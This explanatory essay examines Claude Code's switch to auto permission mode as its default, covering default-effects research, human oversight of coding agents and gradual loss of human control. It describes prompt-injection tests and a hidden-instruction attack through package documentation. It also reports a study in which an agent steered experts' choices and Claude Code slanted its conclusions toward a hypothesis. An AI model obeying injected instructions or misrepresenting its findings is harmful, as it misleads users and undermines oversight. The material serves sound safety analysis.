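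But these users wanted fewer prompts, and auto mode was only one way to achieve that. Another was sandboxing, which Codex relies on. Anthropic considered it safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic had also designed the approval prompt, including the "don't ask again" option, so its interface encouraged some of the behaviour it later cited as evidence of demand.

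Anthropic's announcement also gives reason to think the company led its users. Anthropic wrote that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. Such models are less useful to customers if the product keeps stopping them.

The pricing evidence is mixed. API customers pay for each token, so longer runs bring in more revenue. Pro and Max users pay a subscription, so extra work within their plan's limits uses Anthropic's computing power and brings in no direct revenue. Anthropic started with subscribers rather than API customers, and stopped charging them for the classifier, so token revenue was probably not the main motive. Longer runs may still persuade subscribers to stay or to buy a larger plan. When extra use mostly costs a company money, it may prefer a default that reduces use, as OpenAI apparently did when it stopped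 automatically sending free ChatGPT users' questions to reasoning models.

Anthropic doesn't name competition as a reason for the change, but its announcement compares auto mode with Codex. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each agent with malicious instructions hidden in content it read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, so the models explain nearly all of the gap. The result helps Anthropic promote Claude but provides little evidence about auto mode as a default. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the comparison.

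Competition may still have mattered, because Codex's default already interrupted people less than Claude Code's manual mode did. But by default Codex asks the user before going outside the sandbox, so Anthropic went further than its rival.

User demand is a good explanation for why Anthropic reduced the number of permission prompts, and its commercial interests help explain why it chose a replacement that lets agents run for hours. Those interests rarely conflict with users' interests in everyday work, since users also want finished work with fewer interruptions. They conflict more over accidents. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer bears most of the loss, while the developer may lose only some reputation and business.

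### Small choices in the interface

A default's strength depends on the design around it. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes an experiment in which a default had little or no effect. Opting out was easy and obvious, and participants had no time to get used to the default and no reason to treat it as advice. Willis argues that companies know that these conditions matter, so they surround their own defaults with warnings and recommendations and make opting out inconvenient.

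The table applies this idea to Claude Code.

| Design choice | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| The command-line option for bypass mode is `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Avoiding bypass mode |
| A one-time prompt offers auto mode to some people who had set another mode | Auto mode |
| Approval prompts for shell commands offer a switch to auto mode | Auto mode |
| Most subscribers pay nothing for the classifier | Auto mode |
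| A switch to manual mode by keyboard lasts for one session | Auto mode |
| Auto to manual takes one key press, and the return takes three or four | Manual mode, for that session |
| Enterprise administrators had several extra weeks before the change | Keeping the organisation's existing mode |

"Dangerously" is a fair description of running an agent with almost no checks, but it also makes auto mode look good by comparison. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March as "a safer way to skip permissions", which is true for someone switching from bypass mode. A careful user of manual mode needs to compare auto mode with manual mode instead, and the name "auto mode" includes no warning.

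The one-time prompt is less even-handed, because Anthropic showed it only to people who had already set another mode. A neutral design would also have shown it to the people Anthropic switched automatically.

Dropping the classifier charge also encouraged people to use auto mode, but there is a good safety reason to drop it. If users had to pay for a second model's review, some would choose bypass mode instead.

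Subscribers had one week's notice of the change and enterprise customers had about seven, so enterprises had more time to object. Hightower (2026), in *Claude Code*, explains why an organisation might need that time. If its written security controls say that a developer approves each action, that statement becomes false when the default changes. Freelance programmers may need the time too, because they may have promised their clients the same thing.

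### When a company dislikes the default

A regulator could require agents to start in manual mode. Willis's study of American bank overdrafts suggests that such a rule might achieve little.

Many banks used to let customers overdraw their accounts with a debit card and charged them for it. In 2006 the median debit card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. From 2010, regulators barred banks from charging for overdrafts at cash machines or on one-off card purchases unless the customer had agreed to the service. The regulators cited the success of automatic enrolment in retirement plans and expected most people to keep the new default.

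Banks made a lot of money from these fees and worked hard to get customers to agree. By the end of 2010, 15% of all accounts in a group of large banks had left the default. Among people who overdrew most often, whom regulators particularly wanted to protect, the figure was 45%, and it reached 66% at the banks with the highest rates. By 2012, some large banks were persuading more than half of their new customers to agree.

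The banks mostly stayed within the letter of the law. They sent stamped reply cards, let customers agree by pressing a button at a cash machine, and told them not to "lose" their protection. On forms for new accounts, customers had to tick a box either way, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. In one survey, almost half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. In another, over half of those who had recently paid such a fee didn't believe they had agreed to the service.

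Willis concludes that a default set by law won't hold if a motivated company opposes it and has access to the consumer, the decision is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. All four conditions could apply to a compulsory manual default. A developer that wants longer runs would have a reason to oppose it. The developer also controls the screen, so if a programmer gets 50 approval prompts a day, the company has 50 chances to suggest another mode, far more than any bank had. Choosing among six permission modes is confusing, and new users rarely know how much checking they need.

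The comparison has limits, because banks profited directly from their customers' mistakes and Anthropic doesn't profit when an agent deletes the wrong files. Many programmers would also leave manual mode without any persuasion. Sunstein (2016) explains in *Nudges That Fail* that a default may be weak either because people already strongly prefer something else or because somebody persuades them to leave it.

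Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, add that people may opt out of a default without understanding the alternatives when learning about them takes too much effort. A programmer who allows every Python command just to get a test finished may be doing this. Opting out of a default is therefore weak evidence that people are better off without it.

### When is it better to make people choose?

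Another option is to have no default. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American company. Until November 1997, it told new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Only 5% failed to return it. The company then switched to a telephone system, under which anyone who did nothing was not enrolled.

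After three months, 69% of the employees who had to choose had joined, compared with 41% of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The gap shrank to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The company changed other features of the plan at the same time, but most of those changes made joining more attractive, so they probably don't explain why fewer of the later hires joined.

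Making people choose quickly didn't seem to make them careless. They picked savings rates close to those that similar employees reached after thirty months under the telephone system.

The same paper sets out a model of when a compulsory choice is worth the trouble. Someone whose default doesn't suit them loses an amount L each day until they change it. The effort of changing it varies from day to day, and they act when it falls below some threshold. Their total expected loss, φ, satisfies

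φ = p × m + (1 − p) × (L + φ)

where p is the chance that they act on a given day and m is the average effort on the days when they do. This rearranges to

φ = m + L × (1 − p) / p

The last term is the daily loss multiplied by the average number of days they delay.

Waiting for a convenient day to choose a permission mode can make sense, but people who give too much weight to today's effort wait too long. Suppose the effort of choosing varies evenly between one and nine minutes from day to day, and a poorly suited default wastes 3.5 minutes a day. Suppose also that the user gives time lost after today half its true weight. The user then chooses only when the effort is below five minutes, which happens on half of all days. The expected loss is 6.5 minutes, made up of 3 minutes of effort and 3.5 minutes from an average delay of one day. Being required to choose on the first day would take five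 minutes on average, so this user would be slightly better off without a default. For a user whom the default already suits, a required choice would waste those five minutes.

The table extends the example to 100 new users and a default that suits 70 of them. All the numbers are invented.

| How the other 30 behave | Total loss with a default | Total loss if everyone must choose |
|---|---|---|
| They notice the poor fit and change it, as in the example | 195 minutes | 500 minutes |
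| They don't notice for 20 working days and lose 3 minutes a day, but would choose correctly if asked | 1,800 minutes | 500 minutes |
| They don't notice, and all 100 users would choose no better than a coin toss | 1,800 minutes | 3,500 minutes |

The first row is closer to a manual default and the other two are closer to an auto default, because too many prompts are easier to notice than too few. Asking users to choose is then valuable only if they know enough to answer.

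Carroll and colleagues reach similar general conclusions. A default works well when people have similar needs. An active choice works better when their needs vary and they tend to procrastinate, but worse when they know too little to choose. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an employer could ask people how much they want to save, which most people have some idea about, and keep a default for how to invest the money.

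An agent's setup could make the same division. Most users can say whether a project is a private experiment or contains live customer data, even if they can't estimate a classifier's error rate. The product could ask about the project and choose the mode based on the answer.

In the model, the best default is sometimes one that clearly doesn't suit many people, because they change it immediately if it suits them badly enough. Manual mode is partly like this, because people who want the agent to have more autonomy have a reason to switch quickly, while people who want to check each action are already in the right mode.

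This is a good argument for manual mode if the people who leave it choose a sensible alternative. The June figures suggest many didn't, since a quarter of sessions started in bypass mode and broad allow rules were common. The model also assumes that whoever sets the default cares only about the people affected, which isn't quite true of a company selling an agent.

### Novices, experts and administrators

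Novices are the least able to choose a permission mode, so a default probably serves them better than a compulsory choice. Having them approve every command adds little protection if they can't read shell commands, and a sandbox or a second model would do more. Novices who want to learn programming have a separate reason to stay involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends low agent autonomy for building skills, because people learn by doing some of the work themselves.

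Experts' needs vary more, and they know more about their own projects, so an active choice suits them better. They should make that choice for each project, because the same programmer may want different modes for a prototype and a payment system.

Administrators often know things that neither the developer nor the employee knows, such as what the company has promised its clients, so it makes sense for them to choose the default for employees and decide which modes to forbid. But they are still setting a default for other people, and 550 employees at one company may do as many kinds of work as 550 separate subscribers. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes from research on trust that no single way of involving humans works in every setting.

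The type of action matters at least as much as the type of user. A programmer can usually undo an agent's bad edit, but changing the permission mode afterward doesn't help if the agent has published a password or deleted the only copy of a database. The retirement model leaves this out because it assumes a poorly fitting default causes a small daily loss that ends when the person switches. For irreversible actions, a default that suits most users could still be bad if it occasionally ruins somebody's work.

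### Designs between manual and auto mode

Designers can vary the default by risk, as auto mode already does to some extent. It exempts reads and ordinary edits from review, and Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A stricter version would also ask the user about some of the actions whose risk falls between these two groups.

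Anthropic's March figures allow a rough estimate of the downsides of this. The classifier's quick first check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After the slower second check, it flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted missing more dangerous actions in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

If Claude Code asked the user about every action that the first check flagged and the second cleared, the user would see about 81 prompts for every 1,000 harmless actions, or four a day for the programmer with 50 actions a day. If users refused half of the dangerous actions they were asked about, the share of all dangerous actions stopped would rise from 83% to about 88%. This estimate is rough because the figures for dangerous actions come from only 52 cases.

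Another reason to ask the user about these actions is that the user knows what they meant, while the classifier has to infer it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the shared history. But people also approve things they shouldn't. Yan's participants approved almost half of the unrequested actions that a model had passed to them.

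Permissions that expire would address a different problem, which is that people save rules when tired and then forget them. If a programmer has four useful allow rules and each expires after a month, renewing them means four extra prompts a month. However, the agent's developer decides what expires. In Claude Code, a saved rule for a shell command lasts longer than a switch to manual mode made from the keyboard. Willis gives the older example of Microsoft's Internet Explorer, where users who turned off advertiser tracking had to do so again every time they started the browser.

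A reminder would be less intrusive than expiry but probably less effective. Carroll and colleagues analysed a survey sent to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined their retirement plan. Of the 123 who answered its questions about saving, 3.3% (about four people) joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't respond. The group that answered was small, but the results provide no evidence that thinking about saving was enough to make people join.

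Autonomy could also increase with experience. Many users already grant more over time, and a product could start them in manual mode and suggest auto mode after a number of sessions. But it is hard to decide what counts as experience. A user who has approved fifty actions may understand the agent, or may have stopped reading the requests. A record of how often the agent needed correction in a given project would be a better basis for suggesting auto mode, although rare accidents might not appear in it for months.

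One product could combine these designs, with a setup question about the project, a few prompts for irreversible actions, and rules that expire. Too many of them would bring back the constant interruptions that led users to bypass the checks.

### Should anyone require human approval?

In its February study of autonomy, Anthropic opposed rules requiring a person to approve every action. It argued that such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should look at whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it.

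Willis also doubts that protective defaults work when a company opposes them, but she concludes that the remedy is to back them with substantive regulation. For agents, that might mean that no permission mode can turn off a few safeguards against irreversible actions.

The "deployment overhang" Anthropic described in the same study isn't necessarily a problem. If autonomy is a design decision, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues, a highly capable agent can still consult its user before each action when that suits the task. Developers still have to justify choosing a permissive default, even when a better model makes one possible.

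*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) goes further, arguing that people face greater risks as they give up more control, and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. This argument counts most clearly against bypass mode. Auto mode is harder to judge, because the user can interrupt at any time but another model decides on nearly all individual actions. People who think human control requires a person to judge each risky action will reject auto mode as a default, while those who think it is enough to set the limits and be able to stop the agent may accept it.

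Anthropic's statements in March and August are compatible, though its position seems to have changed. In March it compared auto mode with careful manual review, and recommended it only where approving everything wasn't worth the effort or people had already stopped. In August it compared auto mode with the average user, who isn't careful. The group that gets auto mode without asking for it has changed, and now includes careful reviewers who had never saved manual mode as a setting. They have the most to lose from the new default.

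Willison accepts the argument about approval fatigue but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden instructions. In his example, a software package's documentation includes an instruction for the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command looks routine but installs a second package that steals data. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop this and prefers to limit the data and tools an agent can reach.

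His objection applies to manual mode too, since a person would probably approve the same command. The consequences of a reviewer's mistake therefore seem to matter more than whether the reviewer is a person or a model. For new users, the most defensible default would restrict the agent to the project, as Codex's sandbox does. A second model would review routine requests to go further, and the agent would ask the user only about the few actions that nobody could undo.

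## Could defaults shift control from people to AI across society?

Someone who uses an agent in auto mode leaves perhaps 50 small decisions a day to a classifier. One person's decisions have little effect on anyone else, but a default can affect a very large number of people at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power, as organisations gradually replace human work and judgement with AI. The paper is about AI in general, but defaults are one way this could happen.

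### The argument in steps

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people's interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and those wages give companies a reason to make what people want. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would need people less, and people would have less money and bargaining power to steer them with.

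Competition would keep the process going even if no manager wants people in general to lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that give AI systems more control to outcompete those that insist on strict human oversight.

Applied to permission settings, the argument has five steps:

1. A few companies choose the starting mode for a very large number of users.
2. Some users keep that mode only because it is the default.
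3. Work habits, staffing and skills adjust to agents that run without approval.
4. Returning to closer supervision becomes expensive.
5. People have less influence over what gets done, although nobody chose that outcome.

The market for coding agents seems concentrated. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports that Cursor's agents, Google's Jules and Devin together accounted for less than 10% of autonomous-agent activity in public GitHub projects. Most of the rest came from a few larger products, such as GitHub Copilot and Codex. Research on other defaults makes it likely that some people will keep whichever mode they start in. The evidence for the last three steps is much weaker.

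### How much can one setting add up to?

A default's direct effect on aggregate delegation, the total work handed over by all users, is roughly

increase = f × d

where f is the share of users who follow the default and d is the extra share of their work that they hand over because of it. If 40% of users follow the default and each hands over an extra 5% of their work, the total rises by 2% of all users' work. These numbers are invented, but they show that a default can affect many people and still change the total only slightly. If the same users reorganised their work over two years and handed over an extra 30%, the total would rise by 12%. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether habits and staffing adjust.

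Firm-wide settings can multiply the effect, because one administrator chooses for hundreds of people. Employees may also be less willing to change a mode their employer picked. In February 2026, Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and connected it to the company's sales, support and data systems. Vorwerck reports that Garner's platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, and most of his colleagues now use auto mode in every session. Vorwerck doesn't say who chose that mode, so a single decision could have affected up to 550 people, but possibly fewer.

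Administrators can also make a whole firm more cautious. Disabling auto mode stops hundreds of people from using it, including those who would have switched to it themselves. Firm-wide settings make people's choices more alike, but not necessarily more permissive.

### Does the product matter more than its default?

People give AI models more freedom in some products than in others. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had a model rate the autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Conversations in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, which can also run long tasks.

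About a third of that gap arose because people produce different things with each product. The other two-thirds arose because people delegated more of the work in Claude Code when doing the same tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt.

Claude Code users also choose the most capable models more often, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

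This is some evidence that a product's design influences how much people delegate. But Claude Code still asked for approval by default when Anthropic collected the data, before August. People left more to the model in the product with more approval prompts, so permissive defaults can't be the main reason for the gap.

Different people also choose different products, and the same person may choose a product to suit the job. Someone who wants to discuss a draft will probably open a chat, while someone who wants a finished file may use Claude Code. Among respondents to an Anthropic survey, women's share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. Their share of automated sessions, in which the user hands over a task with little further input, was 7.3 points lower. Women made up only 12% of the sample, but the difference shows how a product's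 automation rate can depend on who uses it.

Automation is harder to attribute to default settings on Anthropic's API than on Claude.ai, its chat site. In the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic classed 77% of business API use as automation, compared with about 50% of Claude.ai use. But often no person is present when a company's software sends a request, so a high rate is unsurprising whatever the default.

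The API's automation rate had fallen sharply by February 2026, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows were classified. The Decoder reports that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share of use. A product's automation rate can therefore change a lot even if nobody delegates more or less.

New capabilities may also matter more than defaults. In the data behind *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the number of developers starting to use Claude Code rose steeply around the release of Opus 4 in May 2025, and the number starting to use Codex jumped in early June, when OpenAI gave its agents internet access. Other changes may have contributed, but neither rise required a new default permission mode. Price probably matters too, though these sources don't measure its effect separately.

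### Do habits, staffing and skills adjust?

Garner Health is the clearest example of a company reorganising its work around auto mode. Its engineers follow a standard process in which an agent picks up a task, researches it, challenges its own assumptions and then writes the code. The agent stops to ask a person only when it needs information it can't find. Garner says auto mode made this process possible, but doesn't attribute that to auto mode being the default.

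Companies may also change their staffing. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, describes making teams smaller as an obvious first step for companies whose developers have become more productive with AI. It also suggests retraining some workers for the later stages of development, or keeping everyone and taking on more projects.

A company that cuts staff after adopting auto mode would find it harder to return to close supervision. Suppose ten programmers can each supervise four tasks a day in manual mode, or 40 in total. In auto mode each can handle eight, so the company keeps only six programmers, who complete 48. If the company returns to manual mode after an accident, the six can complete only 24 tasks a day, 40% fewer than the original team. The company could change the setting in seconds, but it would have to hire four people to get back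 to 40.

The numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence that companies have become stuck this way. Individual engineers still switch to closer supervision for sensitive work, as Kunsman does at Gusto, so going back to it isn't always difficult. Garner has also kept some decisions for people. Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve actions that communicate with others, such as sending emails.

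Closer supervision also requires people who know what to look for. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. The skill then becomes scarcer, which makes AI more necessary.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). According to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*, some feared losing the deeper skills needed to write and check code. One said that less experienced colleagues came to them with questions less often.

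However, the same employees said that they could fully delegate only 0% to 20% of their work, and that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was tasks nobody would otherwise have done. If that is typical, part of the growth in delegation adds to what people do instead of replacing it. The survey is from August 2025, and agents have improved a lot since.

In Anthropic's 2026 survey, which linked about 9,700 people's answers to their usage, 68% of respondents said they were learning more with AI, and this share was about the same however much they automated. But people can misjudge their own skills, and Anthropic acknowledges that the survey doesn't rule out a decline in skills. A better test would give people faulty code to check without help, then repeat the test after they had spent a year using manual or auto mode.

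### People are still the bottleneck

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that when developers adopted AI tools, the amount of finished software didn't grow nearly as fast as the amount of code. If control were passing quickly from developers to agents, we might expect the two to grow at almost the same rate. The researchers compared adopters with similar developers from exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving any public trace.

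The study covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all three at each stage of development.

| What they counted | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
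| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Moving from autocomplete to supervised agents increased commits by about 71% (from 1.4 to 2.4 times the original number), while moving from supervised to autonomous agents increased them by only about 17% (from 2.4 to 2.8 times). In this data, having an agent at all made much more difference than letting it work alone. Most developers who adopted an autonomous agent kept using supervised ones too, and adoption was associated with a roughly fivefold increase in their use of supervised agents.

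Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the small rise in releases to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If AI supplied unlimited output to a stage while human effort there stayed the same, their model implies that the stage's output would grow by at most a factor of

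(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the one before it. If 1% more code raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, then θ is 0.5 and the factor is about 1.26, which means unlimited code would increase output by only 26%. Even if θ were 0.9, output would only slightly more than double.

The study is limited because developers chose their own tools and the data covers only public projects. Eastwood also notes that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't publish software directly. The 30% rise therefore seems to come from autocomplete and supervised agents, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if companies let agents publish.

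For now, these results count against the claim that people have lost control over what software reaches the public. They are less reassuring about the future, because companies have a reason to remove bottlenecks. Eastwood suggests using AI to reduce the red tape around approvals. This may spare employees pointless paperwork, but it may also remove a chance for someone to refuse approval.

### Do people keep the final judgement?

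People can formally stay in charge and still mostly choose what the agent suggests. Anthropic's October 2026 study *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* tested this with analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 of them used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme and recommend whether to expand it.

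Each analyst made four decisions about method, choosing between two reasonable options each time. The researchers randomly assigned the agent a preference for one option in each decision. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to give up that option if the evidence went against it. The analysts didn't know about these preferences.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they had already stated a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. Afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

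With a follow rate of 86%, reversing the agent's preference would change the share choosing a given option by about 72 percentage points (86% minus 14%). This is far more than the average gap of 27 points between opposite defaults in research on other fields. But unlike a default, this agent argued for the option it preferred, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened its preferences.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured applying the programme to every farm, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis (p = 0.069), which accounted for differences between participants. Both tests were for an effect in one direction only, which makes significance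 easier to reach.

The analysts therefore seem to have kept more control over the conclusion than over the method. They could compare their results with a target for how much the programme should raise productivity, but the agent had already influenced how they calculated those results.

Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since every option was defensible. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors in method, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without it. The second group was less experienced, which may explain the difference.

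The analysts' sense of being in charge was also a poor guide to how much the agent had influenced them. Just over half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more of the credit.

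*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) raises the concern that many teams could end up relying on models with the same preferences, but it also provides some evidence against such uniformity. Codex chose methods as varied as those of human research teams, and Claude Code's were considerably more varied. When the researchers prompted both agents towards a particular conclusion, the changes in one agent's methods were essentially unrelated to the changes in the other's, so the two didn't share a bias.

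But the written conclusions were less reliable. When told to favour results that supported a hypothesis, Claude Code produced almost the same range of estimates as before but nearly always presented the evidence as supportive. Someone who delegated the analysis and read only the conclusion could be misled even though the calculations were sound.

### Handing over execution and handing over goals

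A permission mode directly controls only execution. Anthropic found in its session data that users still make most of the decisions about what to build.

A default can affect people's goals only through habit. A programmer who stops following the agent's work may lose track of the project's problems and start asking the agent what to fix next. After enough good suggestions, they may accept its list of fixes without thinking. This is plausible, but none of the studies described here tests whether starting in auto mode makes it more likely.

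People can delegate much of the execution to an AI agent and still choose the goal, as Nuro's engineers do with their overnight agents. The engineers choose a measure of how well the driving software performs, and the agent keeps proposing changes and running experiments to improve the score. The engineers still need to check that a better score means better driving, because the agent will try to improve whatever they chose to measure.

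In other work, execution and goals are harder to separate. The farming analysts had to decide whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. This seemingly technical choice partly determines what counts as success for the cooperative. Manual mode wouldn't help much, because the approval prompt would only show a command that runs a calculation. Asking the user to choose the measure before the agent starts would protect their judgement better.

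Keeping control of goals may also not be enough to preserve people's influence across society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that workers have influence because employers need them. Workers can strike, or refuse to work in an industry they consider harmful. If a few managers set the goals and agents do the rest, far fewer people have a say.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this account and a related one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. The early steps of the argument about defaults depend less on that assumption, because today's agents are already good enough for people to keep auto mode on and for companies to reorganise around it. The last step depends on it much more, because people would lose influence across society only if AI could also replace them in reviewing work, deciding what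 to release and running organisations, where they are still the bottleneck.

Companies can also interrupt the process. Anthropic returned some scripted Claude Code sessions to manual mode 17 days after making auto mode the default for them. That was easy because few customers could have built much around the new default so quickly. The same change would be much harder after several years, once customers had smaller teams and less practised reviewers.

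If competition is as strong as Kulveit and colleagues expect, though, companies will adopt auto mode whatever the developer's default, because those that don't will fall behind. A manual default would then mostly delay the change. The default matters more where competition is weak enough for companies to survive in either mode, but those companies can also more easily return to closer supervision.
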